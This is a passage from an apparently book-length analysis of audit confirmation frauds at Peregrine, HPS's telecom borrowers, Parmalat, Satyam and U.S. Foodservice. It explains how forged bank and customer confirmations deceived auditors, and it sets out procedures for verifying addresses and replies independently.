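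A letter to the bank would have exposed such a forgery, so when auditors and regulators began routinely writing to banks, Wasendorf opened P.O. Box 706 in Cedar Falls. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Iowa's *US Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. US Bank, NA*, he apparently sent the regulators a forged statement that gave the box as the bank's address. In *Testimony of Daniel J. Roth* (2012), NFA's president told a Senate committee that NFA had taken the box number from what looked like the bank's letter acknowledging the customer account. A post office box did not seem odd, because banks often use one to manage the volume of confirmation requests. Wasendorf collected the forms, filled in false balances, forged a signature and mailed them back.

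Peregrine's outside auditor, Jeannie Veraja-Snelling, was a sole practitioner in Illinois. The CFTC (2013) found that she let Peregrine's accounting staff prepare the confirmation request and decide where to send it. They gave her the form and an envelope, and she posted it to Wasendorf's box. Posting it herself kept anyone in the office from intercepting it, but Wasendorf still received it. The staff need not have known about the fraud, since the false address was presumably in the firm's records. The 2011 accounts she certified were wrong by more than $215 million. The CFTC permanently barred her from practising before it.

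The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Default Judgment Order of Permanent Injunction and Other Ancillary Relief* (2013) gives the size of the gap on three dates:

| Date | Balance in Peregrine's records | Balance at the bank |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February 28, 2010 | about $207 million | under $10 million |
| March 30, 2011 | about $218 million | under $10 million |
| July 9, 2012 | about $225 million | about $5 million |

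Wasendorf also prepared in case someone found the real bank. In January 2008 he instructed US Bank not to allow balance confirmations on the account, and he repeatedly asked it to tell him if anyone inquired. According to the CFTC's *Complaint Seeking Permanent Injunction, Civil Monetary Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2013), the bank's computer system carried a note to that effect. An auditor with the right address might therefore have received a refusal, but even that would have been informative, because the bank had seemed to answer every earlier request.

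Hope Timmerman, who helped manage the account at the Cedar Falls branch, testified that Wasendorf was unusually persistent about restricting inquiries. She never asked him why. The CFTC also alleged that she had reviewed a Peregrine financial statement from August 2004 showing about $90 million in the account, which never held more than $54 million.

### The true answer of May 2011

On Friday, May 13, 2011, Timmerman emailed NFA a completed form that correctly gave the balance as $7,181,336.36, when Peregrine had been reporting more than $200 million. Peregrine's compliance officer, who knew nothing of the fraud, had asked her to reply to NFA. This account comes from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Iowa, in a summary of facts that neither the CFTC nor the bank contested. An early press version, which Hancox quotes from the Wall Street Journal, differs: NFA contacted the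 bank itself and then received a contradicting fax from a number that Wasendorf controlled.

NFA had thus reached the real bank more or less by accident, through an honest employee of the firm it was auditing.

Wasendorf learned of the reply from either the compliance officer or Timmerman. He told Timmerman there had been a mistake in the confirmation and got a copy of the form from her. The next business day, he sent NFA a "corrected" version with her forged signature and a balance of $218,650,550.96. NFA accepted it without question.

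Both forms had Timmerman's name on them, and they differed by $211 million. The second matched Peregrine's books, but it arrived only after the company had found out about the first, as Citadelle's correction did at Wirecard five years later. NFA could have called the branch on a number from the bank's own directory and asked Timmerman which form was hers. She would probably have said the first, because she had just sent it.

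Another clue on the genuine form was Box 706, listed as the address of Timmerman's own branch. She returned the form without correcting it. A confirming party is well placed to spot a wrong address, but it may not check unless the auditor asks.

NFA later hired a consultancy, Berkeley Research Group, to review its audits. The National Futures Association (2013) quoted the review's finding that its staff had conducted the audits "in a competent fashion" and that the forgeries were convincing. Attain Alternatives' *PFGBest Update* (2013), a critical summary of the review on an investment firm's blog, reports that the field supervisor in May 2011 did not compare the bank's figure with Peregrine's. The staff auditor accepted the corrected copy and assumed that the supervisor would deal with the matter. It is hard to call the 2011 audit competent, since the purpose of a confirmation is to compare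 the two figures. The summary also reports that 18 of the 23 NFA employees who audited Peregrine between 1995 and 2012 were fresh out of college.

### Why the fraud ended in July 2012

NFA began another examination in mid-June 2012. It told Peregrine that it would now confirm bank balances through a website, Confirmation.com, and that the firm had to authorise this. Wasendorf signed the authorisation on Sunday, July 8. The next day he attempted suicide and left his confession.

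Roth testified that NFA then told Peregrine's staff to go to the bank and put its manager on a conference call. The manager said the account held about $5 million, while Peregrine had reported more than $190 million there the previous Friday. NFA also asked about the balances on its written confirmations from 2010 and 2011, and the manager said those were inflated too.

Peregrine filed for bankruptcy the following day. Wasendorf pleaded guilty to embezzling $215.5 million from more than 13,000 customers over twenty years, and in January 2013 a judge sentenced him to fifty years in prison. In 2015 a court ordered US Bank to pay $18 million to Peregrine's customers, according to the CFTC's *Federal Court Orders U.S. Bank National Association to Pay $18 Million* (2015).

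Moving from paper to computers would not have stopped Wasendorf, who wrote in his confession that he had also learned to falsify online bank statements and that the regulators accepted those "without questions". The new procedure was dangerous to him because the service sent the request to someone it had already identified as the bank's representative, so he could not choose where it went. He could only consent or refuse, and a refusal would have looked suspicious.

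Much of the popular account comes from Confirmation.com, which sells the confirmation service NFA used. In *Confirmation.com's Role Uncovering the PFGBest Fraud*, its founder, Brian Fox (2012), said that Wasendorf resisted "for months" and that NFA began to receive true balances through the website within 24 hours of the authorisation, including one of about $6 million for the end of 2011. Accounting Today's *Audit Confirmations Helped Unmask Peregrine Fraud* repeated the company's claim that its system had helped to uncover the fraud.

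Roth's testimony supports a more modest version. NFA told Peregrine about the change during an examination that was only about three weeks old, and Wasendorf received the authorisation form a week before he signed it. NFA may have raised the subject earlier, but the Wall Street Journal's source also described several days of resistance rather than months. According to Roth, a bank manager gave the first true figure by telephone.

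Sources other than the vendor agree that the switch ended the fraud. farmdoc daily (2016), a University of Illinois publication, says that the ruse continued until NFA moved to electronic statements. A Reuters report, in Fox Business' *Wasendorf Forged Bank Docs for Years to Cover Up Missing Funds*, quotes a person close to the matter who said that Wasendorf's resistance had made NFA suspicious. Most likely, Wasendorf gave up because he expected electronic confirmation to expose him, and an ordinary phone call then revealed how much was missing. NFA may deserve less credit for foresight than it claimed because, as Attain Alternatives points out, an NFA director told the reviewers that Bank of America had stopped accepting paper confirmations some time after 2008.

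By early 2013 NFA had set up a system to receive daily balances from all the banks that held customers' money, compare them automatically with the brokers' reports, and flag any large difference.

### Emails from look-alike telecoms

In 2025 a group of lenders accused a telecom entrepreneur, Bankim Brahmbhatt, of doing much the same with internet domains. The best known, HPS Investment Partners, is owned by the asset manager BlackRock and lends directly to companies. It began financing firms tied to Brahmbhatt in September 2020. Outlook Business' *BlackRock Chase $500 Mn in Alleged Fraud Case*, citing the Wall Street Journal, puts HPS's loans at nearly $430 million by mid-2024 and says the French bank BNP Paribas supplied almost half of the funding.

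The security for the loans was money that large telecom companies supposedly owed Brahmbhatt's firms, so HPS had the same problem as an auditor of receivables.

When the lending began, HPS hired Deloitte to check a random selection of customers. The accounting firm CBIZ later took over with annual audits. According to Eden's *The $430 Million Email*, HPS emailed the customers at addresses that Brahmbhatt had provided, and people he controlled wrote back. Eden runs a company that sells lending software and treats the allegations as settled fact, which they are not. It is unclear how Deloitte and CBIZ obtained the addresses they used. But if Eden's account is right, HPS, like Veraja-Snelling, sent its own inquiries to addresses chosen by the company it was checking.

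In July 2025 an HPS employee noticed something odd about the customers' email addresses. In one example from Bar and Bench's *Gujarat High Court freezes Bankai Group CEO's assets in ₹2,337 crore international*, emails supposedly from the Belgian telecom company BICS came from belgacomics.com rather than its real domain, bics.com. The false domain was plausible because BICS was once called Belgacom International Carrier Services. BICS's security team told the investigators that the company had no connection with the emails.

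The lenders' investigators concluded that every customer email used to verify invoices over the previous two years was fake. In later court proceedings, Brahmbhatt's former companies, by then in bankruptcy, cited 26 fabricated confirmations in the names of 18 telecoms, covering about $158 million of receivables. Anyone who received one of these emails could have spotted the problem by comparing the sender's domain with the telecom's real one.

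According to The American Bazaar, Brahmbhatt's lawyer told the Wall Street Journal that his client disputes the fraud allegations. The lenders sued in New York in August 2025. That November, Bloomberg Law's *US Probes Telecom Companies That Borrowed From BlackRock’s HPS* (2025) reported that federal prosecutors in Brooklyn were looking into him and at least two of his companies. Prosecutors had not announced any charges when Moneywise published *BlackRock was duped into loaning $430M to a telecom entrepreneur*.

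Court orders since then have mainly protected money that the companies hope to recover. Singapore's High Court granted an asset freeze on October 23, 2026, and on November 2 the Gujarat High Court in India temporarily froze the assets of Brahmbhatt and his associates. His former companies are seeking about $243 million that they say he diverted. The Indian court found that they had a prima facie case, strong enough on its face to justify protecting the assets for now, but it did not rule that he committed fraud.

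### How to establish an address

An auditor needs an address that the company could not have written or changed. The same goes for telephone numbers and websites. A workable procedure looks like this:

1. **Take only the name from the company.** The auditor copies the confirming party's name and the account or invoice number from the company's records, and sets aside the contact details.

2. **Look the name up elsewhere.** For a bank, a good starting point is the banking regulator's list of licensed banks. For a customer, it might be the official company register or, if the customer is listed on a stock exchange, its published annual report. A web search is weaker, since anybody can put up a website.

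3. **Call the main number found there.** The auditor asks the switchboard for the people who answer confirmations, or for the department that pays suppliers, and asks them where to send the request.

4. **Compare the result with the company's version.** A difference may be innocent, for example because the customer has moved. But the auditor should send the request to the independent address before asking the company to explain, so that the company cannot arrange an answer first.

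5. **Ask the confirming party to check the address on the form.** Timmerman might have noticed Box 706 if the form had asked her to.

6. **Call back about anything surprising.** This includes a reply that corrects an earlier one. The auditor uses the number from the second step, never one printed on the reply.

The third step would have exposed Box 706, since the branch would have given a different address, and the second or third would have exposed belgacomics.com. These checks take perhaps a few calls for each confirming party. That is little work for one bank holding $200 million but a lot for a thousand small customers, so the auditor might check only the largest balances and a random sample of the rest.

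The auditor should repeat the procedure every year. Eden observes that lenders examine the first invoice in a relationship carefully but approve the five hundredth with little scrutiny. If his account of HPS is right, the borrower had years to benefit from that habit.

Calling back also helps when the address was right but the letter didn't reach the intended person. In a small Iowa case described by the Justice Department, a bank employee wrote to the owner of a grain elevator to check that a farmer named Van Mill was storing corn there. The bank received a signed reply confirming that he was. The owner later told investigators that he had never seen the bank's letter or sent a reply, and that there was no corn. The bank had lent Van Mill $873,118.71. If the employee had telephoned the elevator about the reply, the owner could have said immediately that he hadn't sent it.

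### What remains open to attack

An auditor who reads a balance on the bank's own website doesn't need a letter, but does need to be on the real website. In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission complained to a domain registrar about FTC.ReportFraud.site. According to Greisman (2025), in *Impersonation of the Federal Trade Commission and Unauthorized Use of its Logo*, the site closely copied one of the agency's own. A company could copy a bank's login page in the same way and send its auditor the link. The auditor would log in and believe that the balance shown came from the bank. Auditors can guard against this by getting the web address independently of the company, as they would a postal address.

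Registration records show how old a domain is, and if a supposed telecom giant's domain is three weeks old, that is reason to phone the company. But the records often don't name the owner. In a 2023 dispute over amdocs-systems.com, the public record named only a privacy service, and the registrar disclosed other details after a request from WIPO, the UN agency that arbitrates such cases. A domain's age is also a poor guide in a long fraud. The lending to Brahmbhatt's firms lasted almost five years, so a false domain registered at the start would have looked well established by the end.

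An auditor can receive a false answer even from the correct email address. In a lawsuit against unknown hackers, Microsoft (2021) alleged that they used stolen passwords to enter customers' accounts, read their mail and learn about pending payments, and combined this access with look-alike domains to impersonate the customers. If an auditor wrote to a hacked account, an intruder could read the email before the account's owner did.

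Electronic confirmation platforms address several of these problems by checking who is answering. Fox tells auditors to ask whether the service is secure, whether the responding organisation is legitimate, and whether the clerk who replies has authority to do so. For banks, a platform can settle the last two questions in advance, since banks are few, licensed and sent requests every year. Customers are harder to check because there may be thousands of them, many of them small, and the platform may never have dealt with them before. If the platform takes a customer's email address from the auditor, who took it from the company, the company could still direct the request to an address it controls, as with Peregrine's Box 706.

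The platform is a further risk. Soon after Peregrine collapsed, Bloxham (2012), in *Preventing a Peregrine repeat for less than a dollar a day*, pointed out that hackers might break into such a service, that Confirmation.com had almost no competitors, and that no regulator formally oversaw it. The PCAOB said it had no jurisdiction over such firms, and its current standard leaves the auditor to vet the platform. This is harder when the audited company's stake in the platform is hidden, for instance behind a nominee shareholder. An auditor who receives every bank and customer reply through one platform would also have no second channel for detecting tampering, so it makes sense to confirm a few of the largest balances by telephone as well.

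## Sending the request and receiving the answer: Parmalat and Satyam

Peregrine's auditor posted the confirmation request herself, but to the wrong address. At Satyam, and perhaps at Parmalat, the auditors let the company post the requests. The banks were real and their addresses were easy to find, but a company that handles the post can throw away a request and forge the bank's reply.

### What Bonlat was for

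Parmalat began in 1961 as a family business near Parma and grew by selling milk that keeps for months without refrigeration. By 2003 it was Italy's eighth-largest company, with about 36,000 employees. Much of its expansion had lost money. Drawing on what Parmalat executives told Italian prosecutors, Storelli writes in *Corporate Governance Failures* that the founder, Calisto Tanzi, had borrowed heavily to enter crowded markets, lost money in South America, and diverted cash to his football club and his family's tourism companies. Tanzi confessed to taking €638 million for the tourism companies alone.

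Parmalat had to hide its losses from lenders to keep borrowing, so its executives moved the losses into offshore subsidiaries. In 1999 they set up a new one for this purpose, Bonlat Financing Corporation, in the Cayman Islands.

Suppose part of Parmalat has lost €100 million. Instead of reporting the loss, it records the sale of a worthless asset to Bonlat for €100 million. Bonlat now owes it €100 million. But group accounts treat all the subsidiaries as one company, so debts between them cancel out and the loss reappears, unless Bonlat has €100 million from outside the group. Parmalat's executives therefore invented outside customers for Bonlat and a bank account to hold their supposed payments.

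By their own account, every quarter they estimated how much debt Bonlat had accumulated, worked out what results the group wanted to report, and forged documents to cover the difference. In the best-known deal, Bonlat sold a Cuban state importer 300,000 tons of milk powder, enough to make about 60 gallons of milk for every person in Cuba. The powder was supposedly shipped from Singapore. The supplier was a shell company headed, on paper, by Parmalat's switchboard operator, who knew nothing about it. Storelli gives the price as $620 million, while Gumbel's *How It Went Sour* gives $1.3 billion.

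### The letter of March 6, 2003

In 1999 Italian law required Parmalat to change its main auditor, and Deloitte replaced Grant Thornton. But Grant Thornton's Italian firm stayed on as auditor of some subsidiaries, including Bonlat.

American Banker's *A Banker's Roadmap to the Parmalat Scandal* describes how the confirmation came about. Bonlat told Grant Thornton that it had three accounts at Bank of America and authorised the auditors to verify them. Grant Thornton reportedly prepared a request. Three months later a reply turned up on the bank's stationery, dated March 6, 2003, confirming

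- a demand deposit, meaning an ordinary account, of $336 million;
- a securities deposit of $849 million;
- another securities deposit of $3.54 billion.

The amounts in the letter come to about $4.7 billion. The missing assets are usually put at €3.95 billion, which newspapers converted to $4.9 billion, and exchange rates probably explain the difference. By the letter's figures, only about 7% of the total was money on deposit, and the rest was securities that the bank was supposedly holding for Bonlat, but press reports often called the whole sum cash.

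None of the three accounts existed. Fausto Tonna, Parmalat's finance chief at the time, said that he and his colleagues picked Bank of America at random and created the account with a scanner, a computer and a printer. Just Food's *Parmalat reported to be heading for bankruptcy*, citing the Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore, reported that the forgers had apparently scanned the bank's logo. The choice may not have been as random as Tonna said. The bank had arranged $1.7 billion of financing for Parmalat, according to Gumbel, so the executives presumably had plenty of its genuine letters to copy. Grant Thornton could also easily have found someone at the bank to telephone.

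The letter carried the signature of an employee in the New York office that had supposedly received the request. She said she never signed it, and the bank said it never received the request.

American Banker could not say whether Grant Thornton posted the request itself or let Bonlat do so. If Grant Thornton had posted it to the right address, the bank should have received it and replied that it had no such customer. The bank said that nobody had asked, which suggests that the company handled the letter or supplied a false address, although letters do get lost and the bank had an interest in denying that it was asked. The reply that reached Grant Thornton did not come from the bank, and the auditors did not notice. An audit file should show who posted a request, when and to what address, and how the answer arrived.

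The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) later sued Parmalat. According to the SEC's *Parmalat Finanziaria S.p.A*, Bonlat's auditors certified its 2002 accounts on the basis of the forged confirmation. The false balance then went into the group's accounts. In August 2003 Parmalat gave American investors, who were relying on the forged letter without having seen it, a memorandum stating that "Liquidity is high with significant cash and marketable securities balances".

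### The auditor asks again

By 2002 Bonlat's false assets had grown so large that the people inventing them created Epicurum, a supposed investment fund in the Cayman Islands, to take over some of its fictitious claims. TIME's *How It All Went So Sour* reports that Epicurum instead drew the attention of auditors and Consob, the Italian stock market regulator. On October 31, 2003, Deloitte announced that it could not certify Parmalat's accounts because it had too little information about Epicurum.

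Consob had been watching Parmalat more closely since February, when rumours of another bond issue unsettled investors. In early December Parmalat was late in repaying a bond, even though it reported €4.2 billion in cash and similar assets. Under pressure from Consob, Grant Thornton wrote to Bank of America about Bonlat's accounts.

The bank replied that it had "no current account relationship" with Bonlat and that the March letter was false, according to Accountancy Age's *Auditor caught up in Parmalat black hole*. Storelli describes the reply as a three-line fax and dates it to December 9. Taipei Times (2003) reported that the bank told Grant Thornton on a Wednesday, which was December 17. The later date is more likely because Grant Thornton said it immediately informed Consob and the prosecutors, and Parmalat announced the news on December 19.

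By then Parmalat's leaders had told some outsiders about the missing cash. The SEC alleges that on December 9 Tanzi and his son met representatives of a New York private equity firm to discuss a buyout. When one of them remarked on the large cash balance, the son said that the cash was not there and that Parmalat really had only €500 million. The next day, others at the firm told Parmalat that it had to disclose this publicly, and they ended the talks when Parmalat would not.

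Parmalat filed for bankruptcy protection on December 24, and police arrested Tanzi three days later. In January 2004 PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC), brought in by the new management, put the group's debt at €14.3 billion, compared with the €1.82 billion Parmalat had declared.

In December the auditor asked the bank much the same question as in March and needed no better technique. This time the question reached the bank, and a regulator was waiting for the answer.

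### Was Grant Thornton deceived?

Grant Thornton said that Parmalat had deceived it. Luciano Del Soldato, a later finance chief, told prosecutors that two of the audit firm's partners had advised Parmalat to create Bonlat, and Tonna said that the lead partner had helped create Epicurum. Police arrested two Grant Thornton partners on December 31, 2003, and they denied taking part in the fraud. Their accusers were themselves suspects and had a motive to share the blame. If the accusers were telling the truth, it made little difference who mailed the confirmation letter, because the auditors did not want to know the answer.

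Some people at Deloitte had been suspicious for years. Gumbel reports that an accountant in its Buenos Aires office asked so many questions that Tonna dismissed Deloitte from the Argentine audit in June 2000. Deloitte's lead partner in Milan then told the accountant to speak to him before contacting Parmalat. On March 28, 2003, three weeks after the date on the forged letter, Deloitte's office in Malta questioned a $7 billion transfer between group companies, which was also fictitious. Deloitte says that it followed the Italian standards of the time and that the investigation began only after its own review of October 2003. Deloitte is right about the review, since its refusal to accept Epicurum led to the second letter to the bank. But it had certified the group's accounts in earlier years despite objections from within the firm.

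In June 2005 a Milan court sentenced eleven people. Of the Parmalat executives among them, Tonna received the longest term, two and a half years. Tanzi later received ten years. Enrico Bondi, who took over the bankrupt company, sued its banks and auditors. According to Courthouse News' *Parmalat Suits Against BofA, Auditor Dismissed*, Bank of America paid $100 million to settle one suit, in which Bondi had sought $10 billion. A federal judge in Manhattan dismissed three others against the bank and Grant Thornton, ruling that Parmalat could not recover money for a fraud its own executives had committed at least partly for its benefit. The ruling did not depend on whether Grant Thornton had audited Parmalat properly, and Parmalat could still appeal.

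### Satyam's two sets of bank statements

Satyam was an information technology company in Hyderabad with more than 50,000 employees and shares that traded in India and New York. On January 7, 2009, its chairman, B. Ramalinga Raju, confessed in a letter that the company had overstated its cash and bank balances, which were actually $66 million, by more than $1 billion.

The fraud at Satyam began with false sales. The SEC's complaint against the company (2011) described how senior managers had employees enter 6,603 false invoices between 2003 and September 2008. The employees used a special login that counted the invoices as revenue but hid them from the heads of Satyam's business units, who would have known their units had never done the work. *In the Matter of Price Waterhouse and Ors*, by India's securities regulator (SEBI), refers to 7,561 false invoices, plus 27 for customers that did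 not exist.

Since customers normally pay their bills, the managers also needed fake records of those payments. Satyam's main current account was at the New York branch of Bank of Baroda, an Indian bank. SEBI alleged that Satyam received two sets of statements for it. Accurate statements came daily by email, while a false set came monthly by internal courier from the chairman's office and listed payments that nobody had made. Satyam's accountants used the false set to close the books each month.

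To explain where all this money had gone, the managers claimed to have placed much of it in fixed deposits at five other banks. The SEC's figures, in millions of dollars, compare the amounts Satyam reported with the actual amounts. The deposit figures include interest.

| Date | Bank of Baroda, reported | Bank of Baroda, actual | Fixed deposits, reported | Fixed deposits, actual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
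| March 31, 2004 | 64.3 | 3.7 | 252.0 | 4.4 |
| March 31, 2005 | 83.0 | 10.3 | 417.1 | 0.3 |
| March 31, 2006 | 218.2 | 6.3 | 432.7 | 26.5 |
| March 31, 2007 | 79.4 | 11.5 | 780.8 | 13.4 |
| March 31, 2008 | 214.5 | 11.0 | 912.7 | 2.2 |
| September 30, 2008 | 379.6 | 10.8 | 784.6 | 2.1 |

The false figures were consistent with each other. In the year to March 2007, for example, the reported current account balance fell by $139 million while reported deposits rose by $348 million, as though Satyam had moved spare cash into deposits to earn more interest.

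### Requests that went through the company

Satyam's auditors belonged to PW India, a group of Indian firms in the PwC network. The PCAOB (2011) found that the two firms responsible had relied on Satyam's management to send the confirmation requests to the banks and collect the answers. This violated both the American rule that auditors must do these things themselves and the firms' own audit plan.

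In their reply to SEBI, the auditors said that every quarter a manager on the audit team signed a request about the fixed deposits, on the firm's letterhead and addressed to the bank branch. Satyam then sent it to the bank with a covering letter giving its consent. The firm's own manual had warned against this because "there is a risk that the client withholds confirmations" that would reveal a discrepancy, or manipulates the answers.

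The auditors had even less control over confirmations from Bank of Baroda in New York, which supposedly held about three quarters of the money in Satyam's current accounts. SEBI looked at 34 quarters of audits and found evidence of confirmations for only 12. All of these were photocopies of emails that had come through Satyam. The bank told SEBI that it had never received a request from the auditors. One of the audit managers testified that his team had first written to the bank on the form used in India and got no reply. They then learned that American banks wanted a different form, and a Satyam employee in New Jersey became the contact with the bank. Meanwhile, the auditors were writing directly to other banks where Satyam had almost no money.

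The parties disagreed about how the New York confirmations were forged. SEBI's investigators said the seals and signatures were fake. One audit partner submitted a handwriting expert's report to argue that the signatures matched those on confirmations the bank had given SEBI. Some records suggest that the bank faxed its answers to a number the employee in New Jersey had supplied. If so, somebody at Satyam may have kept the genuine signature and changed the balance. The auditors could have ruled out both kinds of forgery by giving the bank their own fax number.

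The auditors had sent requests to a sample of Satyam's customers in earlier years but stopped in 2008 because so few had answered. They used the usual alternative, which was to test invoices and later payments. But they looked for the payments in the monthly bank statements, which the managers had forged to match the false invoices.

### What the banks said when they wrote directly

The auditors had not asked the banks to reply to them directly, but some banks did write to them. A New York Times report, reposted by TaxGuru, gives two examples from the SEC's order. BNP Paribas told the auditors that Satyam had $11.2 million at the bank on March 31, 2007, when Satyam was claiming $108.6 million. A year later, Citibank reported a balance of $330,172, about 0.2% of the $152.9 million that Satyam claimed. The auditors did not follow up on either difference.

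According to SEBI's charges, the auditors received thirteen direct replies from the five deposit banks for the six quarters from June 2007 to September 2008, out of a possible thirty (one per bank per quarter). HSBC and BNP Paribas sent five each. SEBI said that the balances in the direct replies were correct, while those in the letters that came through Satyam matched the company's books.

The auditors denied that they had ignored one set of letters in favour of the other. In their view the two sets complemented each other, because the direct answers covered current accounts and short-term deposits, while the letters from Satyam covered long-term deposits held at other branches. They had written to several branches, so they were not surprised to get more than one answer from a bank.

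The banks reported only small balances directly to the auditors, while nearly all the money appeared in letters that had passed through Satyam. A large bank can answer separately for each branch, but this explanation would make that split a coincidence. According to SEBI, nothing in the direct answers indicated that they were partial. The letters from Satyam gave a single total for each bank's deposits, although the auditors had asked for details of each account, and they carried the address of the bank's head office instead of the branch. One letter, supposedly from ICICI Bank in October 2006, did not name the company whose balance it was confirming.

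As with Citadelle's denial at Wirecard in 2016, an innocent explanation was possible and easy to test. The auditors could have phoned BNP Paribas and asked for a list of every account in Satyam's name.

In 2008 a partner from a PwC firm in another country warned the audit team that its procedures for confirming cash "appeared substantially deficient", but the team did not change them. The SEC said that the fraud could have been discovered that summer if the team had followed the partner's advice.

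Raju tried instead to replace the missing assets with real ones. On December 16, 2008, Satyam announced that it would buy two property and construction companies that his family controlled. Its New York shares lost more than half their value, and Satyam abandoned the deal the same day. SEBI alleged that on December 23 an independent director forwarded one of the audit partners an email, apparently from a whistleblower, describing the false invoices and overstated bank balances, and that the auditors did nothing about it. Raju confessed two weeks later.

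### Why it matters who posts the letter

At each company, most of the evidence agreed because one small group had produced it. Parmalat's executives faked the sales to Bonlat's customers and forged the bank letter that accounted for the proceeds. Satyam's managers forged the invoices, the bank statements showing that customers had paid them, the deposit receipts and the letters confirming the deposits. In each case, a short reply from a bank, sent by a route the company did not control, contradicted all of these papers.

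When the company sends the confirmation request, the auditor may receive only a false answer and have nothing to compare it with. The company usually can't keep the true answer from arriving if the auditor sends the request to the right address, though it can still add a false one. NFA received both a true and a false answer about Peregrine in May 2011, as did Satyam's auditors when a bank wrote to them directly.

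The Parmalat fraud became public within days of the bank's answer. Satyam's audit team did not follow up on the true answers, and the fraud there continued for more than a year and a half after the date of the BNP Paribas balance.

### Penalties and the question of intent

On April 5, 2011, the SEC and the PCAOB announced settlements with five PW India firms. According to the SEC (2011), staff throughout PW India had "routinely relinquished control of the delivery and receipt of cash confirmations" to their clients, and had rarely, if ever, questioned the answers. The PCAOB likewise found that the practice was general and that the firms' quality controls had missed it for years. The firms paid $7.5 million in all, could not accept new American clients for six months, and had to appoint an independent monitor. They neither admitted nor denied the PCAOB's findings.

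PW India stressed that neither regulator had found "any intentional wrongdoing" by the firms or their staff (Governance Now, *No intentional wrongdoing in Satyam case, says PW India*, 2011). This was true, and the finding about routine practice gives it some support, because if the auditors let many clients post the requests, letting Satyam do it was not a special favour to Raju. But the finding is also worrying for investors in those other companies, whose managers had the same opportunity to forge confirmations.

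The auditors also told SEBI that they had physically inspected the deposit receipts, which looked genuine, and regarded the confirmations only as additional evidence. They said that Indian banks were often slow to answer auditors, a problem that the accounting profession and the central bank had both acknowledged. They argued that an auditor is not required to be a detective when trained employees carry out a careful fraud and nothing arouses suspicion.

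The complaint about slow banks is the most persuasive of these, because an audit team with a deadline and no reply will be tempted to accept a letter from the client's finance department. But slow replies don't explain why the team did nothing about the banks that did reply. The receipts couldn't make up for poor confirmations either, since they also came from Satyam. Cash and deposits were as much as 70% of Satyam's reported assets in 2008, so getting an answer from six banks was one of the best uses of the auditors' time.

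SEBI accepted some of the defence, finding no conclusive evidence that the auditors knew about the true daily statements or could have checked the balances through internet banking. It still concluded that they had shown "scant regard" for the auditing standards. In January 2018 it barred firms in the Price Waterhouse network from certifying the accounts of listed Indian companies for two years, as The Hindu reported. The firm disputed the findings, and an appeal tribunal set the ban aside in 2019.

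Satyam, under new owners, paid $10 million to settle with the SEC and $125 million to settle an American class action. In 2015 a court in Hyderabad convicted Raju and nine others, including the two partners who had signed Satyam's audits, for their part in the fraud, and they appealed.

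## When the real bank or customer gives a false answer

An auditor can write to a real supplier at its real address, receive a genuine signed reply directly, and still be deceived if the signer lies. This happened on a large scale at U.S. Foodservice, an American food distributor, and possibly at Longtop, a Chinese software company. A bank can also mislead an auditor without lying, as the dispute over Kangde Xin, a Chinese maker of plastic film, shows.

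### The rebates at U.S. Foodservice

U.S. Foodservice bought food from manufacturers and sold it to restaurants and canteens. Royal Ahold, a Dutch supermarket group, acquired the company in April 2000. According to the SEC's *Complaint* against four U.S. Foodservice executives, the company made no significant profit on most of its sales. Most of its operating income came from promotional allowances, which are rebates suppliers pay to distributors that buy enough of their products.

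The executives received bonuses if the company met its earnings targets. When it was going to miss one, they recorded enough fictitious rebates to cover the shortfall. The SEC put the total at $700 million or more for 2001 and 2002.

An unpaid rebate is a receivable, so the auditor, Deloitte, asked the suppliers to confirm what they owed. Mark Kaiser, the chief marketing officer, provided the figures and signed the requests. Each request set out a short calculation, such as this one for Koch Poultry at the end of 2001:

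$1,650,000 owed at the start of the year − $2,315,725 paid + $3,850,000 earned = $3,184,275 still owed.

The supplier signed below a statement that the information was correct except as noted, and returned the form to Deloitte's office in Baltimore. The SEC's documents differ on whether Deloitte or the company sent the requests, but the replies came from real suppliers.

On the day Koch's owner signed, he obtained a second letter from a U.S. Foodservice vice president stating that Koch owed $68,075.97. This side letter listed the false and true figures in separate columns. The false column showed U.S. Foodservice buying 45 million pounds of chicken in the year, and the true column showed 10,866,269. The SEC's *Complaint*, filed in January 2007 against four suppliers' representatives who had not settled, gives these details. The table adds prosecutors' figures for General Mills from Hays (2005),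 *9 Executives Face Charges of Sales Fraud*.

| Supplier | Year-end | Amount confirmed to Deloitte | Amount owed, according to the authorities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Koch Poultry | 2001 | $3,184,275 | $68,076 |
| Hunt-Wesson | 2001 | $4,475,159 | nothing |
| General Mills | 2001 | $13.44 million | under $2.5 million |
| General Mills | 2002 | $36.64 million | under $1 million |

### Why the suppliers signed

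A supplier that overstated its debt would normally risk having to pay the excess. The executives at U.S. Foodservice removed that risk. They or their subordinates phoned suppliers to tell them a letter was coming and ask them to sign it without objection. If a supplier balked, they said the figure was just "an internal number" and the company would not try to collect it. If the supplier still objected, they sent a side letter promising the same thing in writing.

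Some suppliers asked for that protection themselves. A U.S. Foodservice executive testified that Ken's Foods would not sign without a letter stating that it did not owe the money. According to the SEC, Hunt-Wesson's vice president for business development drafted his own side letter disputing the figures, had U.S. Foodservice countersign it, and sent Deloitte the false confirmation a day later.

A supplier that had a side letter risked little by signing a false confirmation, and it might lose a large customer if it refused. David Kelley, the acting US attorney in Manhattan, said the motive was "to maintain a very important business relationship". A lawyer for John Nettle, who signed for General Mills, said Nettle "was pressured into signing these letters" and was very sorry.

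A few suppliers had closer ties to the company. The SEC alleged that Timothy Lee, the head of purchasing, befriended employees of several suppliers and told them in advance about the Ahold takeover. Prosecutors accused the heads of two seafood suppliers of making about $1.5 million by buying U.S. Foodservice shares before the announcement. Anyone who had traded on such a tip would have found it hard to refuse Lee a favour, and Deloitte could hardly have known about the trading.

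In January 2005, the SEC charged the first nine employees and agents of suppliers (SEC, 2005). By January 2007, it had brought actions against 30 people for signing false confirmations (SEC, 2007). Many settled without admitting or denying the allegations, typically for a $25,000 penalty. In *Public Employees' Retirement Ass'n v. Deloitte & Touche LLP*, a ruling on Deloitte's liability, federal appeals judge Wilkinson (2009) wrote that seventeen people associated with suppliers had pleaded guilty to criminal charges.

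The four executives eventually pleaded guilty too. A jury had convicted Kaiser in 2006, but an appeals court ordered a new trial because of errors by the trial judge. Kaiser had argued that Lee was responsible and had scapegoated him. Kaiser changed his plea to guilty in August 2011, and a judge sentenced him to 46 months in prison, LawFuel reports.

### What Deloitte's tests missed

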